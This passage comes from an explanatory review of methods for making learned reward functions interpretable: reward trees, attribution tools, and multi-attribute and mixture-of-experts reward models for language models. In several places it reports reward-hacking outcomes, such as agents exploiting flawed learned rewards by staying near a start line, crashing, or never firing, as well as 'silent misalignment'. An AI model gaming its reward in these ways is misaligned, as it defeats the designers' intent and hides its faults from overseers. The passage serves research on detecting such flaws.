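The method can't detect features outside the 15 attributes, and its edits may change more than intended. Making a response less clear may also make it longer or less accurate, and we can't tell from the new score which change mattered. *RATE* (2024) rewrites each response twice, which helps correct for these side effects.

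### Testing proposed reasons

RewardExplainer, the method that He and colleagues used to find biases and build counterexamples, has no fixed list of attributes. It is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses, is told which one scored higher, and proposes reasons for the difference, such as the use of bullet points. The researchers trained it in five steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote reasons for 4,825 pairs of responses, and the explainer learned to imitate them.
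2. The explainer proposed reasons for another 4,000 pairs.
3. For each reason, a second language model added the feature to the lower-scored response and removed it from the higher-scored one.
4. The reward model scored both edited responses. A reason passed if adding the feature raised the score and removing it lowered the score.
5. Further training, with direct preference optimisation, made the explainer more likely to propose the kind of reason that passes.

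They then tested it on three reward models, with 300 new pairs of responses and three reasons for each pair. In one test, another language model was given a reason and the two responses without their scores, and had to pick which response should score higher if only that reason counted. The other test repeated the edits from step 3. The table gives the range of results across the reward models and versions of the explainer.

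| Source of the reasons | Judge picked the higher-scored response | Passed the edits in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attributes from Jiang and colleagues | 72–74% | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o | 75–79% | 35–38% |
| RewardExplainer after step 1 | 61–80% | 25–40% |
| RewardExplainer after step 5 | 82–92% | 38–48% |

The gap between the two columns reflects explanations that are plausible but lack causal evidence. Any accurate description of how the responses differ can pass the first test. For example, if the higher-scored response is both longer and more accurate, the reason "it is longer" leads the judge to the right response even if length had no effect on the score. The second test can detect such reasons, and more than half of the fully trained explainer's reasons failed it in at least one direction.

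Passing the second test isn't proof either. Any change in the right direction counts, however small, so edits that moved the score up or down at random would pass both ways about a quarter of the time. The explainer was also rewarded during training for passing this test, so it may partly have learned which features tend to raise a score when another model adds them, regardless of their role in the original comparison.

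One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to change a single feature. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed reason for one response's higher score was that it answered directly before giving context. The lower-scored response was muddled about whether cattle have wings. Adding a plain statement at the start that cattle cannot fly raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, but also made it clearer about the facts. To remove the feature from the higher-scored response, the editing model moved the conclusion to the end, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75, but the model also reworded the explanation of why cattle can't fly. Directness may have caused both changes in score, but the added clarity and the rewording could also explain them.

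Explanations can also help people repair a reward model. When He and colleagues trained one reward model on counterexamples based on the biases discovered in it, its score on a benchmark for reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2. The explanations contributed 2.5 points of the 8.5-point improvement, and additional training data alone could account for the rest.

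### Tracing the score through the network

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software for looking inside a reward model. The model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, and adds up the results. The list of weights, w, is the model's scoring direction. The reward is wᵀh + b, where b is a constant.

The network builds up h in steps. It starts with a representation of the last token, and each layer then adds the output of two components. The attention component brings in information from other positions in the text, and the other, known as an MLP, processes each position separately. Since h is a sum, the reward is too:

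$$r=w^{\top}h_{\text{start}}+\sum_{\ell}\left(w^{\top}\text{attn}_{\ell}+w^{\top}\text{mlp}_{\ell}\right)+b$$

If h had only two numbers and w were (2, −1), a component that added (3, 1) to h would contribute 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 points. The software calculates this contribution for every component, and the running total after each layer. For a pair of responses, it subtracts the rejected response's figures from the preferred one's, which shows where in the network the gap between their scores arises. The formula leaves out a rescaling step just before the score, which Nadaf treats as part of w.

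Nadaf tested the software on two open reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, using about 695 pairs of responses for each. In Skywork, the gap between the two responses' scores typically reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, this happened earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way through, and varied more from pair to pair. For helpfulness, safety and correctness, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in both models. These results could suggest that the last few layers determine which response is better.

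A large contribution doesn't prove that, because an early component's contribution leaves out its effect on what later components add. To measure the full effect, the software can run the network on the preferred response, replace one component's output with its output on the rejected response, and record how much the reward changes. Nadaf did this for all 64 components, but for only one pair per category in each model. The table shows how well the ranking of components by contribution matched their ranking by effect, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

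| Category of the pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

A component's contribution therefore did not predict its measured effect. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed 5.60 points, more than any other component, but replacing its output had almost no effect. The first layer's MLP had the largest effect, 30.31 points. Nadaf explains that other parts of the network can make up for a missing late component, while later layers can't recover from damage to an early one.

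Both extremes may be partly due to the procedure, however. Apart from the rescaling, nothing after the last MLP could compensate for a change in its output. But the software replaces outputs position by position, only up to the end of the shorter response. If the rejected response was shorter, the last token, from which the network computes the score, kept its original output, so replacing the last MLP could have no effect. The effect of the first MLP is suspiciously large. Exchanging the whole response would change the reward by exactly the gap between the two scores, which averages 6.4 points for helpfulness pairs in Skywork. A change of 30 points suggests that mixing two texts put the network in a state that no real text produces. Nadaf acknowledges that interventions can do this, and that results from single pairs are only rough estimates. Six pairs are too few to show how often contributions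 and effects disagree.

The figures for ArmoRM are even less certain. It scores 19 objectives separately and weights them differently for each prompt, so it has no single scoring direction. The software uses the average of the 19 directions instead.

The library also looks for directions that represent concepts. In Skywork, adding a direction for "agreement" to h raised the reward linearly, by about one point per unit. But by default the software adds the direction at the final layer, where the reward formula guarantees a nearly linear change. In a separate test with two pairs of responses, the same model penalised flattering agreement with false claims. Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. This would explain both results, but no experiment separated the two kinds of agreement.

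### Predicting scores for new inputs

Developers need explanations mainly for behaviour they haven't tested yet. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, measured whether explanations help with such behaviour. Each explanation shows two short stretches of behaviour that start in the same state and then diverge, with the average reward for each. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a viewer may infer that the reward function penalises swerving. A program searches for informative pairs, such as two similar stretches with very different rewards.

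The researchers used a simulated burning building where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. The agent's reward function was learned from demonstrations, not preferences. In place of a person, they trained a neural network on 800 explanations, represented by 46 hand-made features such as the average distance from an object. The network then predicted the rewards for behaviour it had not seen. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real rewards, so they could account for no more than 36% of the variation. The network did much better than when it was trained on random pairs of trajectories, but a person would be unlikely to study 800 examples, and the network was tested only on behaviour in the same building.

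RewardExplainer can explain pairs of responses that it did not see in training, but it must be told which response scored higher. Predicting a score in advance requires general rules. He and colleagues condensed the explanations for 100 pairs into 15 such rules for one reward model. One rule is that the model favours plain answers with little extra commentary, and another is that it favours answers that go beyond the question and add background. Both may be true for different prompts, but the rules don't specify when each applies, so they aren't enough to predict how the model will score a new response.

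None of these methods has been shown to produce explanations that let people predict how a reward model will score the unfamiliar behaviour that a policy reaches in training, where overestimated rewards do the most damage. Researchers could test this by having people record their predictions before a policy is trained, then comparing them with the scores the policy's behaviour receives. Even accurate predictions of the scores would not always be enough to predict what an agent learns. In the environment with two goals, the rewards from the network that detected missing goals were far from the true ones, but the agents trained on them still went to a goal.

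## Can a reward function be learned as a readable tree of rules?

A post hoc explanation of a network can be wrong. A decision tree doesn't need one, because the rules that people read are the ones that produce the reward. To find the reward for a step, a program starts at the top of the tree and works through yes-or-no tests, such as "is the car less than 2 metres from the goal?", until it reaches an end point called a leaf. Each leaf gives one reward value to every step that reaches it. Bewley and Lecue published the first method for fitting such a reward tree to people's choices.

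### Between a weighted sum and a network

The simplest readable reward is a weighted sum of features, but it works badly when more of something is good only up to a point. Suppose an aircraft should stay 20 units behind another. A weighted sum can reward being closer or farther away, but it cannot favour 20 over both 5 and 50 unless someone supplies "difference from 20" as a feature. It also cannot express a sudden penalty for flying below a safe altitude. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the main limitation of one earlier approach to readable rewards is that it assumes a linear reward.

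A neural network can represent both requirements, but nobody can read it. A tree can represent them with a few rules, for instance by giving separate values to distances under 15, from 15 to 25, and over 25. However, all steps in a leaf earn the same reward, so a tree can only approximate a gradual change with a series of jumps. A close approximation needs many leaves, which makes the tree hard to read. With fewer leaves, each covers a wider range of distances, and the agent earns no extra reward for improving its position within that range.

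### Growing a tree from comparisons

Suppose a robot should drive to a charger, and the only feature is its distance from the charger in metres. A person watches three trajectories of four steps each and prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C.

| Trajectory | Distance at each step | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 4, 1, 1 | 8 |
| B | 6, 4, 4, 1 | 4 |
| C | 6, 6, 4, 4 | 0 |

The program first estimates a return for each whole trajectory. Bewley and Lecue treat a clear answer as a 90% probability that the chosen trajectory is better. Their choice model, which uses a normal distribution where Bradley–Terry uses a logistic one, converts this into a gap of 1.28 between the two returns. The three gaps cannot all be 1.28, because A's lead over C must equal the sum of the other two gaps. The program therefore picks the returns with the smallest squared error, which are 0.85, 0 and −0.85. Only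 their relative spacing matters here, so the table uses the round numbers 8, 4 and 0.

Next, the program shares each return over the time steps. The answers don't show which steps made A better, so every step gets an equal share: 2 points in A, 1 in B and 0 in C. The reward of a leaf l is the average share of all the steps in it:

$$r_l=\frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,\hat g_i/T_i}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

Here ĝᵢ is the estimated return of trajectory i, Tᵢ is its length, and nᵢₗ is the number of steps it spends in the leaf.

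The tree starts as a single leaf with a reward of 1, which gives all three trajectories a return of 4 and so predicts none of the choices. The program then looks for a distance at which to split the leaf. If it splits at 2.5 metres, the near leaf contains two steps from A and one from B, so its reward is (2 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.67. The far leaf's reward is 0.78. The predicted returns are then 4.89 for A, 4.00 for B and 3.11 for C, which are consistent with all three choices. If it splits at 5 metres, A and B tie at 4.125, so the program chooses 2.5 metres. In a real task, it tries every leaf, every feature and every useful threshold, and repeats the search after each split.

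Finally, the program prunes the tree. A further split at 5 metres would not improve the predictions, because the tree already predicts all three choices correctly. Pruning removes such splits by adding a small penalty for every leaf to the prediction error and keeping the tree with the lowest total.

The far leaf still has a reward of 0.78 per step, although the person never approved of being far from the charger. Its steps get credit because they belong to trajectories that later did well. In this example the near leaf has a higher reward, so the robot still has a reason to approach. In other cases, sharing credit equally among steps can lead to causal confusion.

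Bewley and Lecue chose equal sharing after trying more sophisticated methods. Fitting the leaf rewards by regression gave extreme values to leaves that only an especially good or bad trajectory had visited, even if it spent just one step there. TrueSkill, a system Microsoft developed to rate video game players, gave plausible rewards for a fixed tree. But the program would have had to rerun TrueSkill for every possible split, and each run took seconds.

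### Four tasks and 62 participants

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks. The agent has to swing a pole upright and hold it there in Pendulum, land a spacecraft gently in LunarLander, find food in a maze while avoiding lava in FoodLava, and drive around four obstacles to a randomly placed goal in RoboCar. For each task, the researchers first trained an agent on a hand-written reward and recorded its trajectories. A simulated labeller then made 600 comparisons of these trajectories, and the researchers trained five new agents on the resulting tree.

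With simulated answers, the new agents did as well as the original one in Pendulum and RoboCar and slightly worse in the other two tasks. A plot of the FoodLava tree's nine leaves showed that the area with the highest reward extended below the food, and some agents stopped there, just short of the food.

The researchers then showed the same trajectories to 62 people, some experts in reinforcement learning and others with no relevant background. Each person judged ten pairs per task, giving 620 comparisons for each task. The resulting trees worked nearly as well as those learned from simulated comparisons in LunarLander and Pendulum but failed in FoodLava and RoboCar. Participants had also ranked the tasks by how hard they were to judge, and this ranking predicted where the method would succeed. In FoodLava, the tree gave a high reward to the whole upper third of the maze, so agents crossed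 most of the maze but had no incentive to continue to the food. Most recorded trajectories that reached the upper third had gone on to the food, so the importance of the final stretch could not be learned through equal sharing.

### Why RoboCar stayed near its starting line

In RoboCar, agents trained on the human answers sometimes drove to the goal and sometimes made no attempt to reach it. The tree's main rules explain why. The car starts at a vertical position of y = 0, facing right.

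| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.16 from the goal | Highest |
| Between 1.16 and 5.84 from the goal | Positive, but smaller |
| Farther away, with y outside the range −1.64 to 1.68 | Negative |
| Farther away, y inside that range, facing away from the goal | Positive |
| Farther away, y inside that range, not facing away | Negative |

The rules for short distances make sense, but the others penalise a car for leaving a narrow corridor around its starting line and reward it for facing away from the goal. Bewley and Lecue trace the corridor rule to the recorded trajectories. The goal was easiest to reach when it lay straight ahead, so most successful cars had never left the corridor. They attribute the direction rule to the obstacles, because successful cars often had to turn away from the goal to get around one, while many unsuccessful cars drove straight at the goal and got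 stuck for many steps. A rule against touching obstacles would have been better, and was possible because contact was among the tree's inputs. The researchers don't know why the tree didn't include one, but suggest that participants may not have penalised collisions consistently.

Since every reward comes from a particular leaf, the researchers could also follow how the rules affected training. By episode 50, one agent had learned to avoid two leaves with negative rewards, and it explored less from then on. Its visits to the goal peaked around episode 700 of 1,000 and then declined. Total reward alone would not have shown the difference between two late episodes that both ranked in its top 10% by learned reward. The car reached the goal in one, but in the other it drove straight ahead although the goal was behind it.

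Bewley and Lecue recommend more balanced data, or comparisons of the agent's own behaviour while it learns, but they did not repair the RoboCar tree and train again. They read the tree after they had seen the agents fail, so they were using it to explain a known problem.

### Freezing the reward too early

It is hard to decide when to stop collecting comparisons during training. One of the researchers was the only human labeller in FoodLava and LunarLander, and in an initial attempt labelled comparisons only during the first 100 episodes. The reward then stayed fixed while the agent kept training. The agent soon collected high rewards from the tree, but its true performance gradually fell.

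The trees showed what the learned rewards were missing. In FoodLava, the area with the highest reward was again larger than the food. In LunarLander, the tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent descended fast and crashed. These rules could separate bad early behaviour from better behaviour, but not nearly right behaviour from right behaviour.

In a second run of each task, Bewley and Lecue spread the same number of comparisons over 300 episodes in FoodLava and 190 in LunarLander. The highest-reward area in FoodLava no longer extended beyond the food. The new LunarLander tree penalised descending faster than 0.55 and rewarded descending slowly. Both agents performed nearly as well as the original agents, which had trained on the hand-written rewards, and they saw no later decline in either. The FoodLava result is reasonable evidence that performance was stable, because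 training continued for 100 episodes after the reward was fixed. In LunarLander it continued for only ten, compared with 100 in the first run, so a decline had little time to appear. Each kind of run was also done only once.

### Flying an aircraft with 30 features

Bewley and colleagues moved to a harder setting, in which an agent controls a simulated fast jet. In the Follow task, the agent has to turn and fly in formation with another aircraft. In Chase, it has to pursue an erratically moving aircraft while staying at or above an altitude of 50. In Land, it has to approach a runway. The reward models received 30 features, such as altitude, roll angle and distance to the other aircraft. A simulated labeller made 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories.

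They also changed how trees grow. The original method chose splits that made the per-step shares within each leaf as similar as possible. This is fast, but only loosely related to predicting people's choices. The new method picks the split that gives the fewest wrong predictions of those choices. It also regrows the tree from scratch after each update, because trees that grew from their previous state tended to keep poor early rules.

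To compare reward models, the researchers trained agents on each and measured their regret on a scale set by two other agents:

$$\text{regret ratio}=\frac{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{learned}}}{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{random}}}$$

J is an agent's return under the true reward. Of the three agents compared, one uses the true reward, one uses the learned reward and one acts at random. A ratio of 0 means the learned reward worked as well as the true one, and 1 means it was no better than acting at random. The table gives medians over ten runs.

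| Task | Neural network | Tree, new splitting method | Tree, original splitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | .000 | .120 | .284 |
| Chase | −.030 | .040 | .126 |
| Land | .014 | .050 | .062 |

With the new method, making the reward function readable reduced performance by 12% of the possible improvement over random behaviour in Follow, 7% in Chase and under 4% in Land. The negative value for the network in Chase means that its agents did slightly better than agents using the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward guided them better. Plots of the flights showed few obvious failures with the new trees. In Chase, agents from the best run dropped below the safe altitude in 8 of 500 flights.

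The gap was largest in Follow, which has the simplest true reward:

$$R=-(\text{distance}+0.05\times\text{closing speed}+10\times\text{up error})$$

Up error is the angle between the two aircraft's upward directions. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees may come closer to networks as the true reward gets more complex and less linear, though three tasks are too few to confirm this. That pattern would fit the staircase problem, because the reward here improves steadily as the distance shrinks, and a tree can only raise it in jumps. All three terms were among the 30 features, so a weighted sum could have represented the reward exactly and been easier to read than a tree, but the comparison did not include one. A tree makes more sense for Chase, whose true reward has an ideal distance and a sudden altitude penalty.

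Reward models that predicted choices more accurately did not always produce better agents. In the Follow and Land tasks, the new trees predicted the labeller's choices more accurately than the networks did, but agents trained on the networks' rewards flew better.

### Reading a tree with 17 leaves

The researchers examined the most successful Chase tree. Its 17 leaves used all four features of the true reward, and one rule gave a low reward below an altitude of exactly 50. But the tree had not learned the ideal distance of 20. The lowest distance in any of its rules was 43.3, so it did not distinguish between flying 40 units behind the other aircraft and flying 20 behind it. It also used features outside the true reward, such as closing speed. Agents trained on this tree nevertheless did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, so a reader who noticed the error about distance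 would have been wrong to expect poor flying from it.

A tree also lets people trace a reward back to the answers behind it. The leaf for flying too low contained 30 steps from four trajectories. Bewley and colleagues looked for comparisons between a trajectory that had entered this leaf and one that had visited the neighbouring leaf, on the safe side of the altitude rule. In all 49 they found, the labeller had preferred the trajectory that stayed out of the low leaf. Someone who doubted the rule could review those answers. By contrast, the leaf for distances of more than 73 had a suspiciously high reward. It contained a single step, which had received its share of the credit for one of the best flights in the data.

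The researchers could spot these errors easily because they had written the true reward. An expert without that formula would have to notice that a rule about the ideal distance was missing, which is harder than recognising that an existing rule is wrong. The analysis also covered only the best tree from one task.

### Trees that learn from raw inputs

Each rule in these trees tests one feature, so a tree is readable only if its features mean something to people. The RoboCar tree could test whether the distance to the goal was less than 1.16 only because the designers had supplied that distance as a feature. Engineers with experience of flight simulation helped choose the 30 aircraft features. Christiano and colleagues had used deep networks partly to avoid choosing features by hand. One-feature rules are also of little use for images, because a single pixel carries almost no information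 about what an image shows.

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, tried to remove the need for chosen features. Their rules can combine all the inputs, and instead of sending a step definitely left or right, each rule gives a probability of going left:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(w^{\top}x+b)}}$$

Here x is the input, w and b are learned numbers, and β controls how sharp the decision is. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path. If the first rule sends an image left with probability 0.9 and the next sends it left with probability 0.8, the image reaches the leftmost leaf with probability 0.72. Small changes to w and b change these probabilities smoothly, so the usual cross-entropy loss on comparisons can be used to train the whole tree, as it is for a neural network.

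The trained tree can give rewards in two ways. The soft reward averages all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. The hard reward uses only the most likely leaf, so a person can trace the reward back through a few decisions.

In CartPole, a cart must balance a pole and stay within 2.4 units of the centre of its track. Kalra and Brown trained a four-leaf tree on simulated comparisons of random behaviour, in which the pole nearly always fell before the cart left the track. The tree had only two inputs, position and angle, so they could plot each rule completely. The plots showed that the tree rewarded a small pole angle but had no clear boundary for the cart's position. Agents trained on the tree's hard reward still earned a perfect 200 points, because the cart started near the centre. When the cart started at the edge of the permitted range, these agents earned 7.7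 points, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. A neural network trained on the same comparisons had a similar fault, and agents trained on its reward earned 20.7 points. The researchers call this silent misalignment, because normal test results don't reveal it.

They then tested images, using two grid worlds and two Atari games. Every square in the grid worlds showed a handwritten digit whose value was the true reward. The table gives the percentage of the best possible return for the grids and the average score of the middle half of the results for the games. The Atari rows use the better of two training methods for each kind of tree.

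| Task | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–3 | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0–9 | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Breakout | 29.3 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

The hard reward is easier to trace, but it worked less well than the soft one in all four tasks. Kalra and Brown suspect that the hard reward gives the agent too little guidance in complex games. In Breakout, the better soft tree had a higher plain average than the network (83.5 against 58.3), but the results varied so much that a few very good runs may explain the difference.

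The rules also became harder to read. With digits from 0 to 3, a picture of each rule's weights showed recognisable shapes, such as the vertical stroke of a 1. But the tree for digits 0 to 9 had up to 16 leaves, and the researchers struggled to tell how it sorted the images. In the Atari games, they looked at the frames that each rule was most and least likely to send down the left branch. This is closer to a post hoc explanation than to reading a rule, because a person still has to guess what the frames have in common.

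Such guesses can be useful. In Beam Rider, the screen flashes yellow when the player destroys an enemy, but also when the player loses a life. The frames suggested that the tree gave no reward for the flash, even when the player had destroyed an enemy. Agents trained on the tree moved to one side of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. Agents trained on the network did the same, but the researchers had found no sign of that fault in the network before training the agents.

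Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) kept one-feature rules in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* because rules that combine many features are far harder to interpret. A pilot can check "altitude below 50" but learns very little from a weighted sum of 30 measurements.

### Readable formulas and programs

More recent work has tried to get meaningful features from language models. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had one language model play a stakeholder and another a facilitator. The two discussed a task and wrote a small set of features as short Python functions. For pandemic policy, these could include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the current rules. The program then generated its own pairs of outcomes, which differed in at most two features, so it needed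 no real trajectories. It learned the weights of a linear reward from which outcome in each pair was preferred.

The researchers compared the result with a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description. They measured agreement with the true reward using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where 1 is complete agreement. In a diabetes task that aimed to minimise health risks, learning the weights raised agreement from 0.27 to 0.85. In a traffic task with two competing aims, neither approach did well, and learning the weights gave the worse result when the description was realistically vague. When the true reward supplied the answers, the method needed far fewer comparisons than a neural network trained on real trajectories. So a readable reward is not always less accurate, and its form may help when data are scarce. However, the researchers measured only how the rewards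 ranked trajectories and did not train agents on those rewards. They also leave open whether people can judge invented outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

Reading a program can reveal mistakes before training. *Residual Reward Models* describes a reward that a language model wrote for a walking robot. The reward used sensible quantities (speed, uprightness and height), but it penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second, which the task allowed.

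People can also write the rules and leave only their relative importance to be learned. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, start from a formula that states what a system must do and when, then learn a weight for each part from people's preferences. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians and arrive within a minute. A trip that keeps 3 metres away and arrives 10 seconds early has margins of 1 and 10. If the learned weights are 6 and 1, its score is the smaller of 6 × 1 and 1 × 10, which is 6. If the car comes half a metre too close, the first margin is −0.5 and the score is −3. Because the weights are always positive, a trip that violates the formula can never rank above one that satisfies it, whatever preferences people give. This guarantee is stronger than any a reward tree offers, but it covers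 only the dangers included in the formula.

A neighbouring field, in which a program searches for solutions that balance several goals, also uses trees and rules to represent a user's preferences. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that one method replaced its single tree with many trees, which helped it choose questions but made the result harder to interpret. Averaging several reward trees could make a learned reward function more robust, but would also make it harder to interpret.

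### From simulated labellers to pilots

The aircraft work was meant to capture knowledge that pilots have but cannot easily put into words. In the 2023 study, Bewley and colleagues propose using a pilot's comparisons to learn a tree, which could then score a trainee's flight and show which rules lowered the score. Learning separate trees from several experts might show where the experts disagree. Real pilots' answers would have been expensive to collect, so this study also used a simulated labeller.

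The researchers also tested a less perfect labeller. Trees and networks both still worked with error rates of up to about 20%, and with a quarter of the usual comparisons. The gap between them tended to shrink as conditions got harder. Waiting time would also matter if a person had to answer questions throughout training. The process took 25 to 60 minutes with an agent that plans ahead using a learned model of flight, and about nine hours to reach similar results with the kind of agent that Bewley and Lecue had used.

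Random errors are easier to tolerate than the consistent ones people may make, such as paying too little attention to collisions. In RoboCar, the tree method succeeded with simulated answers but failed with human answers about the same recorded trajectories, so the tree form alone did not cause the failure. The cause may have been the participants' judgements or theFchoice of pairs. The simulated test updated the tree every 60 answers and used it to choose informative pairs, while the survey chose pairs almost at random. Bewley and Lecue did not train a neural network on the 620 human answers, so it is unknown whether a network would also have failed. The regret figures for aircraft measure how much performance is lost by using a readable tree when the labeller follows a known formula, but no study described here measured that loss with people.

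## Can reward models for language models be made readable?

A reward tree for an aircraft is readable because each rule tests a quantity that people understand, such as altitude. A reward model for text receives a sequence of tokens, each of which means little by itself. A rule about the 40th token could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and the same correct answer can be worded in countless ways. Rules could instead test the number of words or bullet points, but ordinary reward models already overrate such surface features. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) add in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that listing features in advance limits what researchers can discover, because people's choices often depend on things nobody thought to list.

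Researchers have therefore let a neural network process the text and tried to make the later steps readable, where the reward is computed from what the network found. They have built rewards from named attributes, specialised sub-models, sparse internal features and criteria written in words. All of these methods build the readable part into the model instead of adding an explanation afterwards.

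### Named attributes

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each response a separate score for each of 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It was trained on ratings from eight datasets. Ratings contain information that comparisons lose, since a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 produces the same comparison as a pair rated 2 and 3.

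A second, smaller network looks only at the prompt x and gives every attribute a weight gᵢ. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The reward is the weighted sum of the attribute scores rᵢ:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,r_i(x,y)$$

Suppose a full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.3 and 0.9. For a harmless prompt, the weights might be 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, giving the answer a weighted total of 0.83 and the refusal 0.36. For a dangerous prompt, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would give the answer 0.34 and the refusal 0.78.

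Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, so a weighted sum of them would have favoured long responses. The researchers corrected each of the other scores by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score, chosen so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. They could do this because verbosity had its own score. The correction may not hold for text unlike the reference data.

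ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model whose network it reused. Most of the gain came from reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult chat comparisons (76.8 against 65.1). The named attributes clearly did not prevent this improvement, but they may not have caused it, because ArmoRM was also trained on additional ratings and comparisons.

The attribute scores remain opaque. An honesty score is a network's prediction of how raters would score a response for honesty. If the raters mistook a confident tone for honesty, confident responses will score higher. In a very small test, with two pairs of responses for each feature, Nadaf found that ArmoRM gave higher scores to confident and heavily formatted responses, while an ordinary reward model gave both lower scores. The weights also come from a network that nobody can read, so a person can see that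 safety counted for 80% of a score but not why.

### Specialised sub-models

A mixture of experts has the same structure as ArmoRM, but nobody decides in advance what its parts should score. Several small sub-models share one large network. A router assigns each sub-model k a weight πₖ based on the prompt, and the reward is the weighted average of the sub-models' scores. All the parts learn from ordinary comparisons.

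By default, the router weights the sub-models almost evenly, and they score responses in much the same way. To prevent this, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) added three terms to the training loss in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*. The first pushes the router to concentrate its weights on a few sub-models for each prompt, the second keeps all of them in use across prompts, and the third penalises sub-models whose scores correlate.

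They tested the result on Reddit comparisons from four kinds of forum: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The training data did not include the forum names. For each sub-model, they looked at the 50 prompts on which it had the highest weight. On average, 85% of these came from one kind of forum, compared with 61% in an ordinary mixture. The sparse mixture was about as accurate as a model with a single score, and one to three points less accurate than an ordinary mixture. On the Reddit data, it predicted 70.2% of people's choices, compared with 70.7% for the single-score model and 72.9% for the ordinary mixture. On preference-700K, a larger and more varied collection, it predicted 83.8%, compared with 83.5% for the single-score model and 84.8% for the ordinary mixture.

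A language model described each sub-model by summarising the 20 prompts on which that sub-model had the highest weight. It described one as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". On the prompts this sub-model mainly handled, it was 32 points more accurate than the average sub-model.

The separation also made it easier to adapt the reward to different tastes. The researchers froze the sub-models and adjusted only the router, using 50 examples of each of seven preferences, such as humour or scientific rigour. Accuracy rose from 46% to 72%, while an ordinary mixture gained about ten points and ArmoRM gained less than one. ArmoRM's list of attributes probably contains little related to humour.

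Later in 2026, largely the same group identified a flaw in these descriptions. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a routing weight shows which prompts a sub-model receives but not how it scores the responses. Someone who knows that a sub-model handles competition mathematics still doesn't know whether it scores short solutions higher than long ones.

Their alternative, called contribution contrast, selects pairs of responses on which a sub-model had a strong influence. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, it calculates

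$$c_k=\pi_k(x)\,\big|\,r_k(x,y_w)-r_k(x,y_l)\,\big|$$

Suppose a sub-model has a routing weight of 0.95 on one pair of responses but scores them only 0.1 apart, so its contribution contrast is about 0.1. On a second pair, its scores differ by 5 but its weight is 0.02, so the contrast is again 0.1. On a third pair, a weight of 0.6 and a difference of 2 give a contrast of 1.2. Choosing examples by contribution contrast would pick the third pair. Choosing by routing weight would pick the first and choosing by score difference would pick the second, although the sub-model hardly affected the reward in either.

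A language model then reads the ten pairs with the highest contrast and describes what they have in common. The new descriptions usually mention a preference, for instance "blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies". On Reddit data, the sub-model and the full reward model favoured the same response in 93% of the selected pairs. In the earlier sparse mixture, with pairs chosen by routing weight, they agreed in 62%. Part of this improvement came from changing the training to encourage sparse and varied contributions instead of sparse routing. Within the same mixture, choosing pairs by contribution contrast gave 93% agreement, while choosing them by routing weight gave 78%. The new model predicted 68.6% of people's choices, slightly fewer than the earlier one's 70.4%.

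High agreement can also mean that all the sub-models do the same thing. In a version without the extra training terms, agreement was almost 100% because the sub-models were nearly identical. A stricter test is to remove a sub-model and see whether the full model's choice changes. Even on the pairs selected to represent the removed sub-model, the choice changed in only 7% of cases on Reddit and 1% on preference-700K. Three of the 20 sub-models trained on preference-700K received the same description, "exact adherence to output-format constraints". Each sub-model still works from a network representation that nobody can read, and a summary of ten pairs may miss much of what the sub-model does.

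### Sparse internal features

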